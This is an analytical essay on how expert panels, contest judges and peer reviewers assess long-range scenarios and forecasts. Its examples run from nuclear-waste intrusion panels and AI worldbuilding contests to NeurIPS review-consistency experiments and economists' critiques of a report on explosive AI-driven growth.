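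The Boston members differed most over injection wells. Sandia had forgotten to ask about these at the meeting, so three members answered by post, without giving reasons, and the fourth was abroad. For a heavily industrialised region more than 3,000 years from now, the three expected 0.01, 2 and 10 wells per square mile every 1,000 years, a thousandfold range. They may have held very different beliefs or just read the question differently. Hora and colleagues were right to have less confidence in these answers.

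Sandia did not average the four teams' estimates, because the teams had defined intrusion in different ways. Its executive summary puts the estimates from Southwest and Washington A between about 1% and 7%, but that range matches the contributions of single futures. The totals were 8% and 41%, so someone who read only the summary would have badly underestimated how worried Washington A was.

### Mistakes a reviewer could have caught

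Benford and colleagues checked their probabilities against the record of past drilling. Over the previous century, people had drilled about one well a year in the surrounding 400 square miles. The site took up about half a square mile, so its chance of being hit was about 0.1% a year. The team assumed that such drilling would happen for only 100 of the next 10,000 years and concluded that the total risk was 1%, but 0.1% a year for 100 years is nearly 10%. That is within their range of 1% to 25%, but it doesn't support their statement that the probability is "a few percent".

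Another problem is that the calculations for Southwest and Washington A leave out the futures that nobody thought of. Sandia's instructions allowed for a class of futures about which people today can conceive little or nothing, and gave it whatever probability the other futures left over. But the probabilities of the named futures in each calculation add up to 100%, as if those futures covered everything that could happen in 10,000 years.

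### What the marker designers did with the futures

Sandia wanted the reports on future societies partly to help design warning markers for the site. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes the second panel, which Sandia set up for this work. The panel had 13 members in two teams, including astronomers, anthropologists, linguists, materials scientists and an artist. They read all four reports, and a member of each futures team, including Vinovskis, came to answer questions.

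The two marker teams used the stories more than the probabilities. Since future visitors might have any language, technology or government, both teams proposed huge earth banks, stone monuments and warnings in several languages, with enough copies to survive vandals and erosion. They also wanted a world map of other nuclear waste sites, partly because they doubted that the US would always control the area.

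Two of the four futures teams had suggested considering no markers at all, since a monument might attract the people it was meant to keep away. Marker Team B rejected this advice because companies were already mining and drilling nearby. The team gave more weight to this activity in New Mexico in 1991, which anyone could check, than to speculation about distant archaeologists. The regulations called for markers anyway.

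The marker teams then gave their own estimates, putting the markers' chance of surviving for 10,000 years at 40% to 85%, depending on the expert and on how technology developed. They disagreed far more about whether people drilling for water, with less technology than today's, would still understand the warnings by then. Three members of Team A put the chance at 1%, and the others at 2%, 20% and 50%. Team B agreed on 30%. Both teams declined to estimate how likely people who understood the warnings would be to obey them. Team A argued that anyone who understood the message and dug anyway would be doing it deliberately, and the regulations covered only accidents.

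### Assuming that nothing changes

Regulators avoid having to predict what future societies will be like by requiring the safety assessment to assume that society stays as it is now. *Influencing Future Exploratory Drilling Rates*, by Van Luik, Patterson and Kirkes, quotes the formula for drilling in section 194.33 of the regulations. The assessor counts the deep wells drilled in the surrounding oil region over the past 100 years and assumes that drilling will continue at that rate.

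The Energy Department's first application, in 1996, used a drilling rate of 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. At that rate, the most likely number of holes into the waste was five, and the chance of none was 0.4%. The department could still show that the site met the safety limits, so it didn't claim that markers would reduce drilling after the first 100 years. The marker panel's probabilities therefore didn't affect the result.

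The rule of assuming no change gives a 99.6% chance of an intrusion. The futures panel's estimates were mostly far lower because the panel expected a great deal to change, including the demand for oil. The rule is probably wrong as a forecast, since hardly anyone expects people to drill for oil at today's rate for 10,000 years. It works better as a stress test. If a site is safe even when people drill into it five times, it matters much less whether the true chance of one hole is 4% or 41%. Critics can also check a count of wells, but they can't check a panel's beliefs about the year 9000.

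The rule has two weaknesses. First, the present keeps changing. Oil companies went on drilling, and by 2014 the official estimate for the next 10,000 years was 67.3 boreholes per square kilometre, with an average of eight holes into the waste. That estimate had risen by 44% in under two decades. Second, the rule guards only against dangers that already exist. Benford and colleagues warned that a drilling rig 10,000 years from now might dig out the whole site in a day, before its crew realised what they had done. An assessment that assumes present-day technology can't include that, and the earlier standard already required assessors to ignore anything worse than drilling.

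Van Luik and colleagues discuss an option that depends less on forecasting. Companies could drill in from the side to extract the oil and gas under the site, so that later generations would have less reason to drill there. The Energy Department had not adopted the idea.

A reviewer of a post-AGI scenario can check one quantity at a time by working out what would follow if it continued at its past rate and comparing the result with the writer's claim, though the reviewer can't assume that everything stays the same. Doing this with Boston's estimate shows that it depends almost entirely on when drilling stops, so a reviewer should have demanded the best reasons for that claim.

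## How scenario contests choose judges, and how far judges agree

Judges in a scenario contest work more like reviewers than Sandia's futures panel did, because they read other people's finished scenarios and pick the best. In the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest, 144 teams described a good world in 2045. The contest is a useful case because the institute published a lot about what entrants had to do, though much less about the judging.

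### The 2022 worldbuilding contest

In the institute's interview, the organisers said the judges would have a month to cut the field to 20 finalists. The public would then have a month to read the finalists online, vote, comment and say which futures they liked. The judges would consider this feedback when ranking the finalists.

A judge would have had to get through almost five entries a day to see them all in a month. A complete entry had about 70 timeline items, two stories of up to 1,000 words each, answers to 14 prompts that could run to 3,750 words in total, and up to five minutes of video or music. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) mentions screening as well as reviewing and judging, so some judges may never have seen the entries that were eliminated at the first stage.

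The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* lists one prize of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000. With 18 prizes for 20 finalists, the judges' biggest decision was which 124 entries to drop. They could also give up to five extra prizes of $2,000 to anything they loved, such as a film from an entry whose world hadn't won, so a prize didn't necessarily mean that they found a world plausible.

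The contest announcement, contest page, interview and newsletter don't give the judges' names or fields, or any scores, so readers can't tell whether an economist looked at the GDP figures or whether the winner won easily. Sandia, by contrast, printed its selection criteria and the names of its panel members.

More is known about the expertise of some entrants. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that second prize went to researchers from CSER, which studies existential risk, and CFI. In their world, Meraki, a supercomputer under an unclaimed part of Antarctica directs continental and regional AI systems that handle much of the world's administration. A judge would have had to decide whether the balance of power required by the rules could last with a single administrative hub, and a political scientist would presumably start by asking who can switch the hub off. It isn't clear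 whether anyone on the panel knew as much about governing AI as these entrants did.

The public feedback may have helped the institute with one of its aims, learning which futures people want. It is less useful as a check on plausibility, since people can like a future that couldn't happen. The judges had also all seen the same votes and comments before they settled the ranking, so even a unanimous ranking would have been weaker evidence than it looked.

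### Rules that the judges had to accept

Some readers thought the ground rules were implausible because they expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. The organiser who defended the rules as "varying one thing at a time" cited the forecasting website Metaculus, which then gave about a 20% chance of a takeoff lasting more than 60 months. If the rules required a takeoff that slow, the future they described had at most about a 20% chance by that forecast, even before accounting for their exclusion of wars and upsets in the balance of power.

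A commenter worked out how much time there might be for a story set shortly before the upheaval. If the world economy doubles in eight years before it ever doubles in two, growth averages 9% a year during the eight-year doubling. If AGI arrives halfway through that doubling, four years of it remain before the two-year doubling begins. A story set five years after AGI would then still take place before the wildest changes.

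The arithmetic is right, but the argument only works if AI can be called "AGI" while the economy is growing at 9% a year. In the interview, organiser Anna Yelizarova defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task, and fellow organiser Anthony Aguirre expected it to make productivity skyrocket. Under that definition, it is harder to see why growth would stay at 9% for years. Another reader objected that even this much growth would upset the balance of power.

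Aguirre acknowledged some tension between the power of AGI and a world that still looks familiar, and said resolving it was part of the entrants' job. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes one finalist that obeys the rules, but in which narrower AI remakes the world and AGI has almost no practical effect. A commenter suggested another solution, in which people ask an AGI to release its inventions slowly so that nobody is too shocked.

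Varying one thing at a time makes sense in a laboratory, where the experimenter can hold everything else constant. AGI would probably change the other things too, so a scenario writer who holds them constant is making a strong assumption. That's fine in a creative exercise, but it limits what the result can mean, because the judges could check whether an entry followed the rules but not whether the rules were realistic. An entry in which one country used AGI to dominate the others would have failed, even if every judge thought it the most likely outcome.

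At best, therefore, the judges assess how plausible an entry is if the contest's rules hold. Suppose a judge thinks the rules have a 20% chance of holding and, if they do, an entry's main claims have a 10% chance of being true. The whole scenario then has a 2% chance in the judge's view, but a high score could reflect only the 10% and how that compares with the other entries.

A commenter pointed out that entrants would make their worlds turn out well by assuming convenient facts that nobody can change, which seems to me a more serious worry for anyone who, like the institute, wants to use the winning entries to inspire policy. The commenter compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. People would have imagined a virus less infectious and less deadly than the real one, and policies based on their stories would have failed. The commenter suggested penalising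 entries that rely on convenient facts, but allowing entries to propose very difficult actions.

This is a better criterion than "plausible" because specialists could apply it to the parts they understand. An AI researcher could list what an entry assumes about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and say which of those assumptions anyone could make true. Wagner, a finalist, later admitted in the comments on the announcement to making the adoption of prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless. Wagner also found many entrants surprisingly gloomy about corporations and the climate, yet unaware that alignment might be hard. A screenwriter might miss that gap, which an alignment researcher would notice immediately.

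### Panels for other scenarios

Two years later, in 2024, the Future of Life Institute did name the judges of its contest *Superintelligence Imagined*, which sought creative work explaining superintelligence and how it might threaten humanity. Nine judges scored more than 180 entries. Six have communications work in their biographies, including the institute's own communications director. The others were the technology chief of a creative non-profit, the head of compliance for Google's hardware division, and Nell Watson, who advises organisations on AI ethics. None of the biographies describes a career in machine-learning research.

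This was a reasonable panel for the contest's most important criterion, how well an entry conveyed the risks to its audience. The judges also had to assess scientific accuracy and plausibility, but their backgrounds prepared them less well for that. The institute published two judges' comments on each of the 13 winners and runners-up, and most of the comments are about length, production quality and audience. One winner was a graphic novel set in 2052, in which a spaceship captain talks to a sentient superintelligence on the way home from Mars. One judge wrote "It seemed plausible to me" without explaining why, and Kahneman and Klein give us reason to distrust that kind of impression.

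Another judge, Justin Liang, was more specific about a video game in which the player runs an AI company. Liang noticed that almost every technological advance seemed to lower the game's "benefit to humanity" score, and couldn't work out why. Liang didn't need expertise in superintelligence to find this possible fault in the game's account of cause and effect, and anyone can check it by playing the game.

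Iowa State University's 2024 contest asked students to invent a game world shaped by AI. According to the university's *Students use humanities, social science research to imagine game worlds*, the judges included scholars of religion and of world languages and cultures, a local author who worked in the university's Graduate College, and a video game executive. The photo captions also list John Monroe, the history professor who led the contest, as a judge. The rules allotted up to 40 of 100 points to the description of the world, based on its treatment of AI, coverage of required topics, originality and coherence, and no points anywhere in the rubric for how likely the world was.

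The second-prize entry began with the Soviet Union conquering the world in the 1950s and ended with a Marxist-Leninist "super-mind" that blurred the line between ideology and religion. The conquest never happened, so the judges clearly weren't rewarding the story as a forecast. A scholar of religion could still say something useful about whether people might come to worship a political machine. The rubric also gave 30 points to an annotated bibliography, in which students explained what they took from each source. Scenario writers could include one too, so that reviewers can separate claims based on research from those the writer made up.

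Unlike contest judges, the readers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race between the US and China to build superhuman AI, commented on drafts and gave no marks. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports that hundreds of people reviewed the text, and it names 79 who agreed to be acknowledged. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher William MacAskill and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI. The page doesn't give their fields, explain how the project chose them or report what they objected to. Not all of them were outsiders, since Nikola Jurkovic helped write the forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive and Tolga Bilge supplied forecasts for the project's research.

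The page thanks these 79 people only for reviewing the scenario, so they shouldn't be counted as endorsing it. The list could include both a critic who rejected the scenario's main argument and someone who corrected a date. The project also ran more than 30 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people act out the development of AGI over four hours. AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists took part, but playing a role isn't the same as reviewing the text.

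The project's offer to pay its critics is more useful as a model. It promised $100 for any error, at least $250 for an argument that would have made the writers change the scenario substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Critics have to produce something specific to be paid, so the project needn't decide in advance whose opinion to trust. But the writers still judge whether an argument would have changed their scenario.

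### Two committees for the same papers

None of these organisers' accounts gives the individual scores that would show how far reviewers agreed. The closest measurements are of how far experts agree when they review research papers and grant applications in fields they know well. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees.

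Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers at random into two committees. Each committee judged all the chosen papers, assigning at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviews, to each. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Committees choosing a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted 22 of those.

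Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. They did not tell the reviewers which papers had a second committee. The conference had grown more than fivefold, but the results hardly changed. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of the disagreements were over borderline papers that either committee might easily have decided the other way, and counting those as agreement reduces the disagreement to 16.0%.

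Area chairs had marked which decisions were borderline, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could also work out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure for random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special attention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
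| Actual choices without borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual choices | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual choices plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

At the most selective level, the committees agreed little more than they would have by chance. They picked 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers to highlight is more subjective than scoring them, because it involves guessing what will interest a broad audience. Contest judges also have to guess what will interest a broad audience.

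The worldbuilding judges shortlisted 20 of 144 entries, or 14%. If they were as consistent as the NeurIPS committees would have been at a 16% acceptance rate, a second jury would have replaced about 13 of the 20 finalists. The three largest prizes went to 2% of the entries, so who won may have depended mostly on who was judging.

### What a unanimous panel can hide

In 2021, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 papers. An organiser who saw only one committee's decision on any of these papers would have thought the reviewers agreed.

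Discussion doesn't seem to make reviewers' scores much more reliable. The average scores of the two 2021 committees had a correlation of 0.575 when authors first received their reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which examines applications for European research grants, cites earlier studies that similarly found that panel discussion reduced disagreement among the members but did not make the final score more reliable.

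The 2014 data may show the same thing. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

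Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel out much of this. On these figures, the average scores of two committees of three should have a correlation of 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's figure for two single reviewers. The correlation may have fallen short of 0.75 because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which made their scores more alike than independent scores would have been.

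Some disagreement remains even among people who know a paper well. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Presumably they valued different things, since careless reading can't explain disagreement about their own papers.

### Are reviewers better at spotting bad work?

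Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with later citations, which tests them against outcomes in a way that no study of agreement can. Seven years after the conference, the scores of 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts. Among rejected papers that they could trace to publication elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to find.

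Chance agreement weakens some of the evidence that reviewers recognise weak work better than strong work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the best ones. But if most applications fall below the cutoff, reviewers will agree on more of the poorer ones by chance. At NeurIPS in 2014, each of two committees rejected about 82% of the papers the other rejected and accepted half of those the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have matched on about 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances, so the real committees improved on chance more for acceptances than for rejections.

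Pairs of reviewers with more expertise in an application's subject agreed no more often about whether it deserved funding than pairs with less. Hiring judges with more expertise for a scenario contest might therefore improve the comments without making the scores more consistent.

### Agreement among grant reviewers

Grant applications are more like scenarios than research papers are, because they describe work that nobody has done yet. Reviewers' agreement about applications is often low. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. These reviewers worked in established fields, and the proposed projects would last years rather than decades.

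*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that the experts reviewing a grant proposal, usually three, agreed very closely even before they met to discuss it. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If so, this may not be the kind of agreement a contest organiser needs. When almost every proposal gets a high score, the reviewers' scores will be close together even if they rank the proposals very differently.

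Choosing reviewers with a particular mix of backgrounds may do little to increase agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether agreement was related to reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, or to features of the applications and the review process. Several of these factors were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small.

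*Registered report protocol*, a plan for research on grant review, observes that no reviewer can know a whole field, so some disagreement between people with different expertise is desirable. In a scenario contest, an economist may give an entry 3 for its account of wages while an AI researcher gives it 8 for its account of how people control AGI, and both scores could be right. An organiser who asks each judge for only one overall mark won't learn which parts of the entry each judge thought were strong or weak.

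### Would contest judges agree less, or more?

I expect contest judges to agree less than NeurIPS reviewers, mainly because they have less to check. A machine-learning reviewer can look for a mistake in a proof or a missing comparison in an experiment, but a judge of a world set in 2045 has to weigh plausibility against hopefulness, and perhaps a good short story against a bad timeline. The 2022 finalists also varied widely. Wagner compared one to a UN report, while another had hive minds living in structures around the sun. Judges who agreed about AI could still rank those two in opposite orders because their tastes differed.

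Judges who disagree about the ground rules might still rank the entries the same way. A judge who thinks the rules are absurd may give every entry three points fewer than a colleague does, which leaves the order unchanged. Conference organisers routinely correct for this kind of harshness, and contest organisers could too. The correction would fail if the judge penalised some entries more than others, for example those in which AGI does the most and the balance of power still doesn't change.

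There are also reasons to expect more agreement. Anyone could enter the 2022 contest, so its entries probably varied more in quality than papers by professional researchers, and judges agree more easily when the differences are large. Some decisions were nearly automatic because any timeline covering fewer than ten years was disqualified. Judges may also agree because the organiser chose people who think alike.

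To find out how consistent its judges are, a small contest would need two juries to read nearly every entry. Having both juries read only ten per cent, as NeurIPS did with its two committees, wouldn't work. Ten per cent of 144 entries is 14, and only about two of them would be finalists. Even with 166 papers, Cortes and Lawrence's estimate of how many accepted papers the other committee would reject had a standard error of about eight percentage points.

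Keeping every judge's scores would take less work than duplicating the panel. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, without duplicate committees. When it simulated two committees of three reviewers each, the disagreement rate matched the 23.0% that NeurIPS had found in 2021. A contest organiser could try something similar if several judges scored each entry separately, before they talked to one another or saw the public's votes.

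## Economists' reviews of a report on explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) links to eight reviews that give the reviewers' reasons, whereas a contest judge may provide only a ranking. Tom Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world. He examined whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. The economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years.

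### The argument under review

Davidson's case begins with a feedback loop. New ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. This may explain why growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to reach 3%. Around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop, and growth in those countries has been fairly steady since. AI that could do all human work would restore the loop, because extra output would pay for extra AI workers.

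In the simplest version, output is *Y* = *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *A* is the yearly output per unit of that stock. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share *δ* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of *sA* − *δ*. That rate doesn't fall as machines accumulate. Today it would fall, because another billion laptops add little if nobody is free to use them. If the AI workers also do research that raises *A*, growth keeps getting faster.

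Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at about 30%, defining it as a period of more than ten years, starting before 2100, in which output per person grows by over 30% a year. Three judgements produce most of that figure:

- a 45% chance that by 2080 there is a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any remote job as well as a top human
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth
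- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it.

These multiply to 27%, and a small allowance for causes other than AI adds about one percentage point. Davidson wrote that the answer might be 15% or 60% on a different day. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson (2021) gave a central estimate of about 25% but firmly endorsed only "at least 10%".

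### Who reviewed it

Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl, Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec were academic economists. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner had trained in economics, and Ben Garfinkel studied the governance of AI. None of the eight was a historian or a machine-learning researcher. Davidson linked only to reviews whose writers gave permission, so there may have been other reviewers. Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl and Aschenbrenner read the final version, while the other four read earlier drafts.

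A historian could have tested the evidence for the feedback loop. Davidson relies partly on the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matches their ranking by original population, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may just have had better plants and animals to domesticate, and a specialist in early farming could say how much that mattered. Garfinkel came closest to filling this gap, because he had analysed the data at greater length than Davidson and disagreed about whether they show growth accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

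A machine-learning researcher could have questioned the 45%. Davidson also believed that a virtual worker would quickly lead to the robots needed for physical jobs. He left his reasons out of the report, and economists aren't well placed to guess whether they were good.

### Ratios and the economists of 1600

Jones's review is the most informative to follow because Jones and Davidson each wrote twice. Jones had already published a paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, which the report discusses at length. Jones praises the report's balance and agrees that growth has sped up enormously. US income per person is now about 100 times what people need to survive. At 2% a year, income multiplies by 100 in only about 230 years, so growth can't have been that fast for much longer than that, or people in earlier times would have starved.

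Jones's first objection was to the inference that growth could rise tenfold again because it has risen tenfold before. That ratio depends on how slow ancient growth was, which nobody knows well, while the absolute increase in the growth rate hardly depends on it.

| Growth before it rose to 3% | Past ratio | Next growth rate if the ratio repeats | Next growth rate if the increase repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
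| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 6.0% |

Davidson accepted this and said it made the argument less persuasive, but replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other says that history only shows growth can rise by about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% would be crazy because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also suggested counting an ancient growth rate only if it lasted for several doublings of the world economy, which would exclude rates near zero.

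Davidson used the story only to answer people who dismiss 30% growth as absurd, and it works for that purpose. It is weaker as evidence that 30% is likely, since Davidson chose the year knowing what happened next. An economist who made the same argument in 1900, when growth was already about 3%, would have waited more than 120 years without seeing 30%. One of Davidson's own models draws future changes in growth at random from past ones, and its results also depend on whether those changes are measured as ratios or increases. In a footnote to the report's current edition, Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson acknowledges that using ratios makes the model predict explosive growth much sooner.

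### A thousandfold rise in 26 years

Jones then asked what 30% growth would mean if it continued. Income would double about every 2.5 years, so people would be 1,000 times richer after 25 years. More precisely, 1.3^25 is about 706, and a thousandfold rise takes a little over 26 years. Over all of history, US income has risen to only about 100 times the survival minimum, so Jones concluded that a single generation would have to achieve ten times as much as everyone before it.

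Davidson answered that for most of history better technology fed more people and didn't make each of them richer, so income per person understates past progress. He thought it fairer to equate ten years of 30% growth with the last 100 years of 3% growth. (Output would grow 14-fold in the first case and 19-fold in the second.) Jones accepted the point about population but thought the length of the boom was crucial. A century of 30% growth would multiply income by 250 billion, but he found a decade "more plausible".

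This concession matters more than either Davidson or Jones acknowledged. Davidson's definition requires a period of just over ten years, so much of what Jones called "very unlikely" was a longer boom than the one Davidson gave a 30% probability. Jones declined to give a probability, which was reasonable for someone who described part of the case as intuition, but it means readers can't compare the two views numerically or tell how much disagreement would have remained.

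Jones also doubted that societies could replace old equipment and skills fast enough as new technology made them worthless, a process economists call creative destruction. Moving from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and trained pilots, and at 30% growth people would have to make an even bigger change within a couple of decades. Aircraft owners and pilots would try to stop it. Jones pointed out that most people already live in countries that fail to use existing technology, often because of bad government.

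Davidson replied that if everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, world output per person would rise a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. He added that AI could supply unlimited therapy, legal advice and teaching without new infrastructure. Jones answered that the first argument is about poor countries catching up, and that nobody had explained how AI would cure corruption or civil war. It also isn't obvious that eight billion people could have a millionaire's houses without a great deal of building. Davidson's reply about politics was better. He argued that if just one region let AI automate its economy, it would grow so fast that others would copy it or be dwarfed by it.

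### The bottleneck objection

Jones thought bottlenecks were "where the action is". In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but the effect on GDP was tiny because corn had become so cheap. Agriculture once made up half of the economy and is now a couple of per cent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet overall growth has slowed. People spend their money on whatever remains difficult, such as surgery, travel and repairs. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, is well documented. Another reviewer made the same point with refrigerators. Factories produce them far more efficiently than before, but people spend the savings on holidays and classes rather than on more refrigerators.

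How much this limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Davidson each calculated what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones said income would rise by 50%, while Davidson, using an elasticity of two thirds, said output would quadruple.

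Davidson's answer follows from a standard formula. If a share *r* of tasks stays as it is and AI provides unlimited amounts of the rest, output grows by a factor of *r*^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*)), where *σ* is the elasticity. The same formula gives Jones's 50% only if the elasticity is about 0.37.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest rise in output, elasticity 2/3 | Largest rise in output, elasticity 0.37 |
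|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 4 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 15 times |

The formula treats all tasks as equally important and assumes that displaced workers don't move into the remaining ones. If they did, every figure would be higher. The table still shows what Davidson and Jones disagreed about. A decade of 30% growth needs a 14-fold rise in output. With Davidson's elasticity, automating about 73% of tasks could be enough, but with Jones's it would take nearly 99%. Economists can study the elasticity with ordinary data, although an estimate for today's tasks might not hold for an economy with very different ones.

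Neither answer to the original question meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth. A fourfold rise takes only about five years of growth at 30%, and a 50% rise takes about a year and a half. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, rapid automation could produce a short surge even if people still had to do some tasks. Such a surge is also compatible with Jones's position, since he objected mainly to growth that lasts.

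Davidson thought that AI workers might keep avoiding bottlenecks by moving to whatever people still wanted, such as treatments that would let people live for 1,000 years. But Davidson admitted having done "very little research" on unforeseen bottlenecks before settling on a 25% chance that one would prevent explosive growth. Raising that estimate to 95%, while keeping the report's other numbers, would reduce the chance of explosive growth by 2100 to about 3%. The reviewers' main expertise is therefore relevant to the number Davidson had studied least.

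### Growth in what?

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek raised a problem that Jones hadn't. GDP counts what people consume and invest in, but most of what an AI system uses, such as energy and server maintenance, is an intermediate good and isn't counted separately. Korinek imagined two islands that trade with each other, one of humans who sell oil and one of AIs that sell services. The AIs' economy nearly doubles every year. The humans' economy grows slowly, because AI services are a small part of what they buy and their own energy gets more expensive.

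This was one of Korinek's central scenarios. If it happened, a forecaster who had said "no explosive growth" would be right by the official statistics while living through the largest economic change in history. Two scenarios might describe the same technology even though GDP soars in one and barely moves in the other. An economist can catch this without making a forecast, by asking the writer whose consumption the GDP figures include.

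Korinek was also wary of extending any growth curve. He gave the example of organisms, which stayed microscopic for billions of years, then became multicellular and eventually grew as large as dinosaurs. Anyone who had extended that trend would now expect animals tall enough to touch the moon. Unlike Jones, Korinek thought people should take accelerating growth seriously for a limited period. He also suggested asking about every input that people can accumulate, not only labour, and Davidson rewrote the report to do so.

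Another reviewer, who spent about seven hours on the material, was more sympathetic. This reviewer found it plausible that AI could completely replace people in producing ideas, asked whether growth would then exceed 30%, and answered "why not?" But the reviewer questioned how long such growth could last. If the most anyone can consume is $4 billion a year, roughly the amount Bill Gates's fortune had recently grown in a year, 30% growth would bring the average person to that level in 46 years. It isn't clear what further output would be for after that.

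Reviewers who knew the same growth models reached different conclusions about explosive growth: that it was very unlikely, that it was possible but might not show up in GDP, and that it was plausible for a few decades. They were not all answering the same question, and the published exchanges don't include comparable probabilities, so their agreement can't be calculated as it could be for contest scores.

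### If AI replaces all labour

Some of these objections assume that people still do part of the work. The table sorts the objections by what they assume and shows what would remain of them if AI did all the work.

| Objection | What it rests on | If AI replaces all labour |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios of growth rates are unreliable | Arithmetic on a historical pattern | Survives, but doesn't touch the feedback loop |
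| A thousandfold rise is hard to imagine | Intuition, backed by history | Much weaker, since all past growth depended on human workers |
| Computers haven't sped up growth | Historical pattern | Fails, because computers automated only some tasks |
| Tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest | Established economics | Fails for labour, survives for other bottlenecks |
| New equipment takes time to build | Established economics; the speed limit is a guess | Partly survives |
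| Displaced workers and owners resist | Historical pattern | Depends on who holds power |
| GDP leaves out much of what AIs use | Established economics | Survives fully |
| Growth laws can break down | Historical pattern | Survives, and applies to predictions of slow growth too |

Jones had anticipated part of this. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but a million more of them won't get anyone across town faster. That requires inventing a faster vehicle. Even a brilliant AI physicist may have to wait years for a new particle collider to test a theory. An engineer or an experimental physicist could judge such delays better than an economist. People might also want humans to do some jobs, such as caring for the sick, even if machines could do them.

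Replacing all labour wouldn't produce 30% growth by itself either. Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. In the simple model above, 30% growth then requires *A* to be 1.4, so a machine has to produce output worth its own cost in under nine months. A reviewer can therefore check how long a scenario's robots take to do this. If they take three years, and nothing else is raising productivity, the scenario's economy can't be growing at 30%.

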